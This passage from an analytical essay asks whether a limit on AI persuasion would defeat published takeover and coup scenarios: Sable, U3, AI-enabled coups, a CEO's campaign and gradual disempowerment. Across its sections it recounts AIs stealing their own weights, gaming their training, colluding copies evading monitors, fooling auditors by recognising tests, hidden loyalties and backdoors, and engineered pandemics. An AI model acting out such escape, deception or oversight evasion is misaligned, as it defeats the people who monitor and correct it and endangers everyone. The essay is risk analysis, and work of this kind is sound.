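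Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell another such story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and SuperSummary's study guide of the same name recounts the plot in detail. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 processors overnight to solve mathematics problems. Sable finds a way to think that will make its next round of training reinforce its own plans. Galvanic then releases Sable to businesses, and its copies begin to coordinate. Sable steals its own weights and gets hold of 2,000 processors by some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail. It freelances under false identities, befriends lonely people, supplies criminals with tools, bribes researchers and sabotages rival AI companies.

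Sable then designs a virus, which escapes from a laboratory and gives people cancer. Each patient's cure takes Sable's public version an hour to design, so humanity runs it on every available processor. Robots replace the workers who die. Sable eventually learns to improve itself without changing its goals, and the resulting superintelligence destroys what is left of humanity.

The table compares the main steps under the total cap. Any step that survives it also survives the skill cap.

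| Step | U3 | Sable | Under the total cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Malware, a spy | Theft of its own weights | Survives |
| Money and hardware | Remote jobs, trading, scams | Theft, fraud, freelancing | Survives, with fewer scams |
| Access to laboratories | Its own companies | Bribes, funding, go-betweens | Survives |
| Weakening opponents | A war between great powers | Sabotage and scandal at rival companies | Doubtful |
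| Mass killing | Pandemic, then armed bases | Pandemic | Survives |
| Replacing workers | Survivors, then robots | Survivors, then robots | Survives |

Very little in either story depends on talking an unwilling person into a disastrous act. U3's most important act of persuasion is convincing other copies of itself, which OpenEye uses as monitors, that they are not in a test and need not report U3. The ceiling claim is only about persuading people, so this doesn't contradict it.

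A limit on foresight would weaken these scenarios more. To start its war, U3 must predict how two governments will react to forged evidence. It also hopes for a nuclear war and doesn't get one. But Clymer writes that U3 expects to win anyway and starts the war only to improve its odds, so the plot would still work without the war. In Sable's story, the virus spreads because a security monitor is distracted, the neighbours are playing bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult, and an infected researcher mistakes his symptoms for stress. Planning all this would take the kind of foresight that people probably can't acquire, but an AI wouldn't need it if it made many attempts and one happened to succeed.

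Yudkowsky and Soares would not object to removing a step from their story. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a note on the book's website, they write that the story "arbitrarily follows one route among many" to the same end. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another note there, describes it as an especially slow and comprehensible version. Their position is fair, since the removal test allows the AI to change its plan and Sable already has several means of getting money, hardware and laboratories. But the story is little evidence for their claim that all the routes end in the same place, because each of the other routes would have to pass the test too.

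AI in Context, a video series, retold the book's story without several of Sable's more exotic abilities. In the book, Sable thinks in long strings of numbers and spreads a single mind across 200,000 processors. In the retelling, it thinks in words and runs as many separate copies. The series' makers, who explain the changes in a document comparing the two versions, concluded that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a takeover.

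### Hired hands, insiders and sympathisers

Lacking a body limits an AI on the internet less than it might seem. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that people already direct air traffic and operate robots from a distance. The AI still needs people for tasks that can't be done remotely.

An AI can hire most of the people it needs. In Clymer's scenario, laboratory workers follow instructions given through earpieces because that is their job. In February 2026, a website called rentahuman.ai began letting AI agents pay people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. *Rentahuman.ai is a stunt, but the architecture is real* (Whatcott, 2026) reports that over 400,000 people signed up within weeks. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk gives a figure of 70,000, of whom only 13% went beyond registering. Neither source is strong, and people who sign up for a stunt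 may not do the work. Still, an AI with money would probably have little trouble finding people to run its errands.

An AI that splits its plan into jobs that look harmless can make do with ordinary salesmanship. A hired worker acts in his own interest, so the ceiling claim does not apply to him, and he has nothing to report. In the earlier example of the guards, an AI with only human persuasive skill did badly once people who refused it began to raise the alarm, but someone who turns down a job photographing a warehouse has nothing to report either. If one person in a hundred will rent servers for an anonymous client at a good price, an AI that needs fifty such people has to write to about 5,000, and the other 4,950 will probably take the message for spam.

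Insiders are harder to recruit. An engineer with access to model weights, or an official with access to military communications, knows that something is wrong as soon as a stranger offers a bribe or makes a threat, so each approach carries a real risk of exposure. Intelligence services still recruit such people without superhuman persuasion, by finding those with debts, grudges or secrets. An AI that could read a company's messages would find these people faster. It could also blackmail someone by simply showing them the evidence, without needing to be eloquent.

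Some people might help the AIs openly. Karnofsky imagines AIs telling people that they will probably end up in charge, and promising to treat their allies better when they do. This bribe becomes more valuable as the AIs' chances improve. Early on, only people who already sympathise with the AIs would accept it, but near the end it might appeal to anyone who wanted to be on the winning side. The AIs would not need a campaign of persuasion to recruit these late supporters, just as coup leaders don't need one to win over the many officials who desert a government once they expect the coup to succeed.

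The more people the AI recruits, the more of them can share what they have noticed. Workers who never learn whom they work for can't betray their employer, but they can still get suspicious. In Clymer's story, the laboratory staff find a dead ferret covered in mould and conclude only that their experiment has gone horribly wrong, but real staff might call a regulator.

### Hidden or numerous

Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a method that catches one of them may catch them all, and its developer can shut them all down together. Safety researchers also control what each copy remembers, which they can use to test it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers have Agent-3 assess the same plan twice, telling it once that the plan is the company's and once that it is a competitor's, and then compare the answers. They also set up false opportunities to misbehave. In Clymer's scenario, U3's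 copies get around such tests by recognising each other through signals that no human tester would think of. This is a guess about future ability, but sameness does help the plotters keep their secret, because copies that share a goal may not produce a single informer, while somebody among 300 million human conspirators would talk.

Karnofsky's AIs need a "headquarters" where they can safely run servers and factories if they are to survive a shutdown. Human allies could own it, so that it looked to the authorities like people renting computers to trade shares. Or the AIs could stay on a company's machines and pretend to still be doing the company's work. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that in revolutions people go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

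These hiding places are small, however. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computation each human-level copy needs, U3's 10,000 chips could run around 100,000 copies, and Sable's 2,000 could run around 20,000. Either group would make a formidable company, but both are far smaller than 300 million. The hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's calculation run in data centres that humans own and can switch off. His AIs therefore can't be both hidden and that numerous unless the copies working for humans join the hidden ones when the fighting starts. His fourth premise is that they will, but he doesn't argue for it.

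An escaped AI also becomes easier to find as it grows. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 10,000 of them cost $175 million a year, and banks and tax offices scrutinize businesses of that size. Clymer's U3 keeps its clusters outside OpenEye small for this reason and does most of its thinking on OpenEye's own machines. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain. As long as the company trusts it, it has better hardware than an escaped AI could rent, and it gets to design its successor. Escape makes more sense for an AI that is about to lose its developer's trust.

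### Which abilities came first

Nearly all of these plans require the AI to break into computers. In 2022, Karnofsky had only a general impression that security holes were widespread and that competent people could find many of them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten discusses more direct evidence, a model that broke out of a test environment after testers had turned off its guardrails. The commenter points out that the environment's software was faulty and that a sound environment would have contained the model, and adds that acting in the physical world still seems hard for such models.

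The evidence from mathematics is stronger. In the book, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Problems, but holds back because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". A real AI solved a Millennium Problem in 2026, so it evidently did not hide that ability, though such systems may still hide other things.

AI solved a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, and broke out of at least one faulty test environment, while the best forecasting bots only matched the best humans and nobody had shown that AI could persuade people to make large sacrifices. A few cases are weak evidence of a pattern, but we would expect roughly this order if AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. A model can practise writing proofs and attacking test machines millions of times because a computer can tell whether each attempt worked,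 but it can't practise starting wars. If dangerous abilities keep arriving in this order, an AI will be able to escape and steal well before it has the superhuman persuasion that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

But besides breaking out, U3 has to stay undetected in a defended network for months, move money and cover its tracks. An escape from a test environment is little evidence that an AI could do any of that.

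An AI that is good at breaking into systems could also help defenders secure them because, as Forethought notes, people have to find a vulnerability before they can patch it. If defenders get to use such AIs first, and on the systems that matter, hacking could become harder as AI improves.

Patching would help less against an AI that already works inside the company's systems. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and U3 fixes OpenEye's security holes itself until it deliberately leaves one open. Karnofsky also doubts that a balance of power among AIs would protect anyone if the defenders' AIs sided with the attackers. In Clymer's story, some rival AIs honestly warn that U3 is dangerous, but officials ignore them because companies that are behind have an incentive to call the leader reckless.

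### Waiting for the physical world

Thinking fast helps only with the part of a job that consists of thinking. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time, and an AI does it *s* times faster, the whole project goes

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. For an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a human, a project that is 99% thinking goes about 34 times faster, one that is 90% thinking goes 8.5 times faster, and one that is half thinking goes barely twice as fast. Hacking is probably near the top of this range. Biology is a good deal lower, and building mines and factories is lower still.

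Clymer accepts this and calls slow experiments U3's biggest bottleneck. U3 gets round it by running thousands of tests in parallel and replacing many others with simulations, and so develops in a few months a weapon that human experts had thought at least a decade away. Parallel tests are plausible for anyone with enough money and laboratories, though they also need more staff and equipment, which others might notice. The simulations are more doubtful, because they have to be accurate enough to replace real experiments, and the AI can check their accuracy only by doing real experiments. Clymer warns that his guesses are probably wildly off.

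The slowest part of a takeover is replacing people altogether. Chips wear out, and AI depends on humans to mine the materials, run the chip factories and repair the power lines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, now at the evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee's median is fifty years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

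Lee's main reasons are that robots' hands are much clumsier than ours, that a robot needing repair every week can't replace a person who works for decades, and that much of the knowledge needed to make chips is in the heads of people who work with particular machines. Lee thinks that if these people all disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the textbooks. Cotra replies that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, and that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on these jobs because chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also thinks a superintelligence might find a way to do without humanoid robots, for example by using small self-replicating machines based on biology.

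An AI could seize control earlier if people kept working for it. Both writers discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he doubts they would put up with it. Whether they would depends partly on persuasion, but U3 keeps its workers obedient by monitoring everything they say and making rebels disappear, and Sable does it by controlling the supply of cures. Human dictators have kept much larger populations at work by similar means.

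An AI that uses violence would struggle to keep the workers it needs. U3's pandemic leaves about 240 million people alive, which is enough by Lee's estimate, but they are scattered and starving, and most of the engineers who knew how to make its chips are dead.

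## Power grabs by people, where AI replaces supporters

An AI that seized power before robots could do every job would still depend on human workers, as human rulers always have. A general needs soldiers who will shoot, a president needs officials who will carry out decrees, and even a dictator needs people to run the power stations. Any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. According to the historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), they called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain their troops would not obey.

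In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could free rulers from depending on human supporters. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. Such a plot can work even if alignment succeeds, because an AI that reliably follows instructions can follow instructions from a single person seeking power. The paper describes three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

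### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

A leader has to earn people's loyalty and can lose it, but a developer could train an AI to obey one person whatever he does. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, since armies and ministries would be under pressure to choose systems that put the law first. But leaders may push for obedience, often with a respectable reason. In one of Forethought's short stories, a head of state insists that new combat robots follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief, and the army is in a hurry because a rival power is arming. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations.

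In that scenario, someone has to persuade generals and legislators to accept the robots. The arguments, about a foreign threat and the chain of command, are old, and politicians with ordinary persuasive skill have often won with them. This risk factor therefore passes the removal test even under the total cap, which limits the AI to the influence a human team could have.

A more careful army could train its robots to judge orders for themselves and refuse illegal ones. The plotter would then have to persuade the robots, and Forethought suggests that he could use AI to write justifications they would accept. The ceiling claim doesn't apply to this case because it is about persuading people.

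Forethought has in mind robots and drones that fully replace soldiers, and armies may not have enough of them soon. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. But a plotter wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out of it, and drones don't need the dexterous hands that robots still lack.

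A secretly loyal AI appears to serve the institution that uses it but really serves someone else. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company best placed to create one. Today, planting a hidden loyalty in a prominent model would take a lot of technical work, and other employees would probably notice. Once AI systems do the company's research, its chief executive could have them plant the loyalty and have each generation of models pass it on to the next. If an army later bought robots built by these models, it might not detect the robots' hidden loyalty even with thorough testing.

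No step in this plan requires persuading anyone. Its success depends on whether auditors can find the AI's hidden loyalty. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but Forethought calls present-day deception of this kind basic and easy to discover. Detection methods will improve too, but they would help less if the auditors had weaker AI than the company they were auditing, or if the company withheld its training data.

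The remaining risk factor is that a few people may have AI abilities that nobody else has. Rising costs could leave only one or two leading developers, and as AI takes over the research inside them, perhaps only executives and senior officials will still use the strongest models. Forethought brings persuasion into its argument here, listing it with weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A plotter with the best hacking AI might take over military robots even if they had no hidden loyalties. A plotter with the best weapons AI and a robot workforce might build a private force in secret, because there would be no human workers to report it. In one story, the government tries to break up an AI company, and its chief executive has his robots manufacture thousands of tiny drones that attack officials and patrol the capital.

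Forethought describes five short scenarios that end in a completed coup, and persuasion is important in only one of them, which is about an elected leader. Forethought also says it doesn't know how much better than humans AI will be at campaigning, deal-making and strategy.

| Risk factor | Where persuasion comes in | Skill cap | Total cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | Getting institutions to accept it | Survives | Survives |
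| Secret loyalties | Nowhere essential | Survives | Survives |
| Exclusive access to hacking or weapons | Nowhere essential | Survives | Survives |
| Exclusive access to persuasion and strategy | Winning over voters and allies | Survives through sheer volume | Mostly lost |

### Making officers expect success

Until machines can replace soldiers, a plotter still has to win over human officers. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, gives reason to doubt that superhuman persuasion would be especially useful for this. Singh compiled a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had been on either side of coups in Ghana. Most said that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported, and that they chose the side they thought would win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

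Singh therefore regards a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such a game as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Officers want to avoid both a civil war and being on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters must do what Singh calls "making a fact", which a review in Australian Outlook describes as bluffing officers into believing that most of the army has already joined. On this view, plotters who capture a radio station should use it to announce that they have won rather than to argue that their cause is just.

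Suppose an army has 100 units, each with its own commander. Twenty commanders support a coup out of conviction, 20 will always oppose it, and the other 60 will join if they believe at least half the army has. If everyone knows the true figures, the coup stops at 20 units. If forged reports convince the 60 that 55 units have joined, they join too, and the plotters have 80 units without changing anyone's opinion of the government. To reach half the army through conviction, the plotters would have to win over 30 of the 60 undecided commanders in private conversations that any of them could report.

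The ceiling claim has little bearing on the forged reports. An officer who joins what he thinks is the winning side believes he is acting in his own interest, and a message as plain as "the Third Brigade is with us" can sway him if it comes from a source he trusts and others confirm it. AI could fake both the source and the confirmation cheaply, for example by imitating commanders' voices in hundreds of simultaneous phone calls and answering a sceptical colonel's questions. In another of Forethought's stories, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, so a colonel who checks with a friend learns that the friend has heard the same thing.

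Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, because generals can use their connections to control what other officers hear. A captain who controlled the army's AI adviser might have that advantage without the rank. A president with loyal machines might not have to bluff. If he had replaced 30 of the 60 wavering commanders with machines and had the support of the 20 committed commanders, he would start with half the army, and the remaining waverers could see that he had it.

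Bluffing doesn't always work, however. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that several coups have failed even though the plotters controlled the national media. In Turkey in 2016, rebels broadcast to the nation from a major television station they had occupied, but President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. The review also notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that starting in 1950 leaves out coups in which ideology mattered. Two such attempts suggest that what people believe limits which bluffs can succeed. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to kill Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. The colleagues stopped believing this when they learned that Hitler had survived, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against him while he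 lived. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to put it down.

Forgeries may also become so common that officers stop trusting any voice on the telephone. This would hurt the plotters but could also hurt the government, since Erdoğan needed people to believe that the face on the phone was his. Orbach expects the winners of future coups to recruit media allies in advance and make the other side's news look fake, much as in an election campaign. Persuasion would then matter more than it does in Singh's account, though a competent press office could probably do the persuading.

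### A chief executive's campaign

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, October 2025) is the clearest published power-grab scenario built on persuasion. Kastner borrows the company OpenBrain and the timetable from *AI 2027* but assumes that alignment succeeds. He also assumes that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has, that OpenBrain has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power badly enough to seize it.

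In the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has a copy of the model Agent-3 that never refuses requests and keeps no logs. It believes it could make all the company's models secretly loyal to him if someone disabled certain monitors. He pretends to be investigating spies and gets a few submissive employees to give him the access. The next models, Agent-4 and Agent-5, are loyal to him, and the government's Oversight Committee arrives too late to prevent this. When some committee members consider seizing more power, Agent-4, by now superhumanly persuasive, talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. The committee and Agent-5 then lobby the government to merge all American AI development into one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. Suspicious rivals get to audit Agent-5 with their own AIs, but Agent-5 recognises the tests and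 fools the rivals.

The campaign begins only then. Agent-5 writes the chief executive's speeches and advises him on his appearance and his posts. It helps other ambitious people too, but it does better work for him and subtly sabotages his rivals at pivotal moments. It also runs most social media algorithms, or at least writes their code, and uses them to promote flattering stories about him. A politician close to him wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people until he holds the real power, like a Japanese shogun ruling in the name of a powerless emperor. In a footnote, Kastner sketches a faster route modelled on Gerald Ford's rise, in which a scandal removes the vice president, the President appoints the chief executive as the replacement, and the chief executive becomes president when the President also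 leaves office.

An earlier draft had a military coup instead. Kastner dropped it because he thought an AI able to defeat the human military with robots could probably also manage something less heavy-handed. A coup is still possible in the story, since Agent-5 has hidden backdoors in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, but the chief executive sees no need to use them. Persuasion is therefore replaceable here. If the campaign failed to sway the public, the chief executive could fall back on force, with more turmoil and a greater risk of failure. He had also taken the decisive step, planting the secret loyalties, more than a year before the election, and the only persuasion that step required was a boss's lie to a few subordinates.

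The campaign may not need superhuman persuasion either. Kastner imagined Agent-5 as superhuman at politics, but he tentatively thinks an AI as skilled as the best humans would have a good chance of success if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on them. This version passes under the skill cap but probably fails under the total cap, because no team of consultants has ever advised every ambitious person in a country at once. Kastner adds that the chief executive starts with power and prestige and, with luck and some political sense, might have risen part of the way without Agent-5.

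A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that slightly biased media and subtle sabotage could achieve so much. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that a weaker AI could hardly raise the odds of the chief executive becoming dictator more than tenfold, and that the initial odds were too low for such an increase to make success likely. The table shows the calculation for three initial odds.

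| Chance without manipulation | Chance after a tenfold rise in the odds | Rise in the odds needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 999-fold |
| 1% | 9% | 99-fold |
| 10% | 53% | 9-fold |

The commenter compared Agent-5's influence with TikTok's a few years ago, arguing that TikTok probably could not have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power and that the losing side would notice any manipulation strong enough to do so. The comment originally described Agent-5 as merely superhuman at politics, but the commenter corrected this after another reader pointed out that it is "wildly superhuman" in *AI 2027*. The commenter then found the story more plausible and gave such manipulation a better than even chance of success, but kept the objection for weaker AIs. On this view, the campaign depends on AI being far better at politics than any human, which the ceiling claim gives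 reason to doubt.

Another participant replied that Agent-5 is a collective of millions. A million robots that fought only as well as experts could probably beat the US army, though a single robot would have to be vastly superhuman to do it. Political messages may not add up like soldiers, however, because voters have limited attention and rival campaigns compete for it. A further comment pointed out that the chief executive needs both to nudge large groups of people and to get particular individuals to do particular things, and while many studies have found that AI can do the first, there is little evidence that it can do the second.

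If the chief executive already had a 10% chance without any secret loyalty, as in the last row of the table, that would be alarming enough, according to one reply, and the hidden loyalty would distract from it. Readers who find the scenario plausible may be responding mainly to how much power the head of a dominant AI company would have anyway.

The chief executive also takes a large risk, because he can't inspect Agent-5's goals any better than the auditors can. Kastner says an AI serving him and an AI exploiting him would look basically the same from the outside. One commenter worried that training a model to hide a loyalty from monitors would also teach it to scheme for its own ends. Kastner hopes this uncertainty may deter people from trying.

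### Elected leaders

Persuasion matters in only one of Forethought's stories. In it, a head of state puts all leading AI development under a new agency and keeps exclusive access to the results. His party wins landslides with finely tuned messages. His AI watches the population while he takes selected opponents to court. He then has it carry out a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign power, which gives him an excuse for emergency rule. By the end, he influences public opinion so much that he can dissolve the legislature with little opposition.

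The gatekeepers in this scenario are millions of voters, so the total cap matters more here than in a military coup. With only a good human campaign, the leader would probably win by less, or lose. But elected leaders have removed the limits on their power without AI. Hugo Chávez, a gifted speaker but well within the human range, failed to take over Venezuela in a military coup in 1992 and won the presidency in an election six years later. He then used referendums and an enlarged supreme court to dismantle most of the checks on him.

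AI could help such a leader without anyone's agreement. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Forethought expects cheap AI labour to let them enforce the law selectively against opponents. A leader could also replace officials who might stall or leak with AI, even in the commissions that oversee elections.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that today's autocrats are limited by needing people to carry out their orders, because most people will refuse to be inhumane beyond some point. The four AI tools that worry him most are autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". He considers the Chinese Communist Party the gravest danger, but he also worries about democratic governments and AI companies, including by implication his own.

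Amodei's claim about propaganda contradicts the ceiling claim. He thinks a much more powerful AI, embedded in people's daily lives for months or years, could essentially brainwash "many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude", which is close to superpersuasion. His evidence is that some people have developed delusions while using today's models and others treat them as girlfriends. Such people are probably unusual, and many of them wanted the relationship. Gressel and colleagues' experiment with AI acquaintances lasted only a week, so it can't rule out brainwashing after years of contact, but nothing so far shows that this would work on most people.

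AI surveillance could help a ruler stay in power without changing anyone's opinion. A powerful AI could read a whole country's electronic messages, list everyone who disagrees with the government, and find groups of dissidents before they grow. Like officers in a coup, dissidents have a coordination problem, because most people who hate a government won't protest unless they expect others to join them. A ruler could therefore make protests less likely by keeping dissidents from finding each other.

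Amodei also suggests that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. This route would be weakened most if there were a low limit on how persuasive propaganda could be. A ruler who also had autonomous weapons could stay in power even if the population despised him. Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

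### The military exception

Narayanan and Kapoor share much of the worry about concentrated power. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they consider a company so powerful that a failure of its AI might bring down civilisation. They call such concentration a bigger problem than AI accidents and say it is why their policy proposals emphasise resilience and decentralisation. Forethought similarly recommends that armies use several AI suppliers, that governments avoid a single national AI project unless other risks make it necessary, and that developers share strategic AI with auditors and all political parties.

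Narayanan and Kapoor differ more with Forethought on whether developers can train an AI to refuse to help with a coup, which is one of Forethought's main proposals. They think such training can't be the primary defence against misuse, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Forethought concedes that some of what a plotter would ask for looks like ordinary lobbying or security work, so it recommends companies also review logs for patterns across many sessions.

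Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences downstream, where an attack would do its damage. The downstream defence against a coup has traditionally been soldiers and officials who refuse to take part, and AI loyal to the coup's leaders would replace these people. The argument for downstream defences is therefore also a good argument for keeping humans in the chain of command.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slow, but their analysis leaves out military AI, which is the most direct route to a coup and the area where that expectation is weakest. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that the forces that slow civilian adoption are weak or even reversed in the military. Sullivan's reasons are that war rewards even a slight advantage, taxpayers and civilians in war zones bear much of the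 harm from mistakes, and secrecy hides failures from outsiders. The Pentagon's AI strategy states that "speed wins" and threatens the resources of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. Israel's AI tools helped its army go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day.

This is good evidence that armies adopt AI quickly, but none of these systems could surround a parliament. In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan cites these contracts to show how much money armies are willing to risk, but they are also mildly reassuring because they involve several suppliers. Forethought recommends this, since a secret loyalty in one company's models would not automatically affect the other companies' models.

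Forethought hopes that suppliers' terms of service will restrain governments, since a government can't change them on its own. But a government can evidently put heavy pressure on a supplier that sets limits. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk over the restrictions in its military contract. Less than a day later, US forces reportedly used the company's model in operations against Iran, though Sullivan does not report whether that use broke the restrictions.

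If Narayanan and Kapoor's ceiling claim about persuasion is true, a plotter can't rely on AI to talk a loyal regiment into mutiny or to make most of the public adore him. He can still deceive the regiment with forged reports or replace it, and being unable to persuade soldiers gives him a stronger reason to automate their jobs. But the soldiers who remain are a better safeguard if AI can't persuade them to join him. A law requiring several human officers to approve any domestic use of armed drones would therefore protect better against a coup if the claim is true.

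## Loss of control through economic dependence

Someone plotting to seize power might replace soldiers with obedient machines to avoid depending on people who could refuse orders. Governments and companies could also stop depending on people without planning to, simply because AI does people's jobs better or more cheaply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could leave humanity permanently unable to influence its own future, even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI ever schemes for power.

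Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Companies also need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so whoever runs these institutions has to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. Even the cruellest regimes relied on human labour and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. If AI did the work, this dependence would disappear. Deliberate steering would also weaken, because employers who didn't need their workers would lose nothing if they went on strike.

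### Work, government and culture

For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to paying for labour, and consumer spending now makes up about 70% of it. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI replaced most workers, they would no longer receive most of the income, and companies would have less reason to make what they want. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't. AI workers can be copied, and employers pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for them. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to vanish, which would make it harder to return to human labour.

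Kulveit and colleagues describe one outcome in which people stay rich through shares or state benefits, but most economic activity no longer has anything to do with them. In a worse outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

The political part of the argument concerns taxes, force and law. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies gains less from its citizens' education and health. Automating the police and army could replace people who can refuse orders with machines that may not. A leader might do this to gain obedience, but a government could also do it only to save money. AI might also draft laws so complicated that citizens couldn't understand them without AI. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing laws were.

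Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition between ideas and customs, which until now have survived only if people adopted them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI could keep such an ideology going without followers. A harmless early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could soon produce the same character in other companies' models.

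### What persuasion contributes

Persuasion is central only to the cultural part of the argument, and even there it works mostly through volume and familiarity. An AI companion can offer unlimited patience and affection at any hour, which most people can't get from other humans. Someone who gets news, advice and company from AI will pick up some of its attitudes even if it never argues especially well. AI could also generate millions of stories and slogans and keep the ones that hold people's attention, as websites already do with headlines.

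Kulveit and colleagues go further in their most extreme scenario, imagining systems that "reliably override human judgment and values". Such systems are impossible if the ceiling claim is true, but the paper's other bad outcomes don't require them. Persuasion also enters politics through lobbying, since companies that profit from AI will oppose rules that limit it. The tobacco industry opposed regulation for decades with human lobbyists.

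All three parts of the argument hold under the skill cap, which limits each conversation to expert human quality. The total cap would weaken the cultural part considerably, because no human team could keep hundreds of millions of people company every day. It would hardly affect the economic and political parts. Software can replace an accountant, for example, by doing the accounts, without having to persuade anyone.

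A limit on foresight wouldn't help either, because nobody has to plan the outcome. It might make things worse, since voters would find it harder to see in time where a long series of sensible decisions was leading.

### The comparison with oil states

Some states already depend on income that their citizens don't produce. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, summarise two decades of scholarship arguing that oil makes a state more likely to have an autocratic government, weak institutions, civil war and slow growth. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have a similar effect. A government or company funded by AI would gain as little from investing in people as a ruler funded by oil gains from building schools.

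Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies to that extent, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold.

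But the examples in *The Intelligence Curse* also show that a state's source of income doesn't by itself determine how it treats its people. Norway has saved over $300,000 of oil wealth per citizen, while most people in the mineral-rich Democratic Republic of Congo are extremely poor. Drago and Laine credit Norway's strong democracy, which existed before the country found oil. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that democracy made the difference.

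Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea reduced them only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, overlooks that generosity when it lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Its advice to pass the tax while governments have a reason to do so is still sensible.

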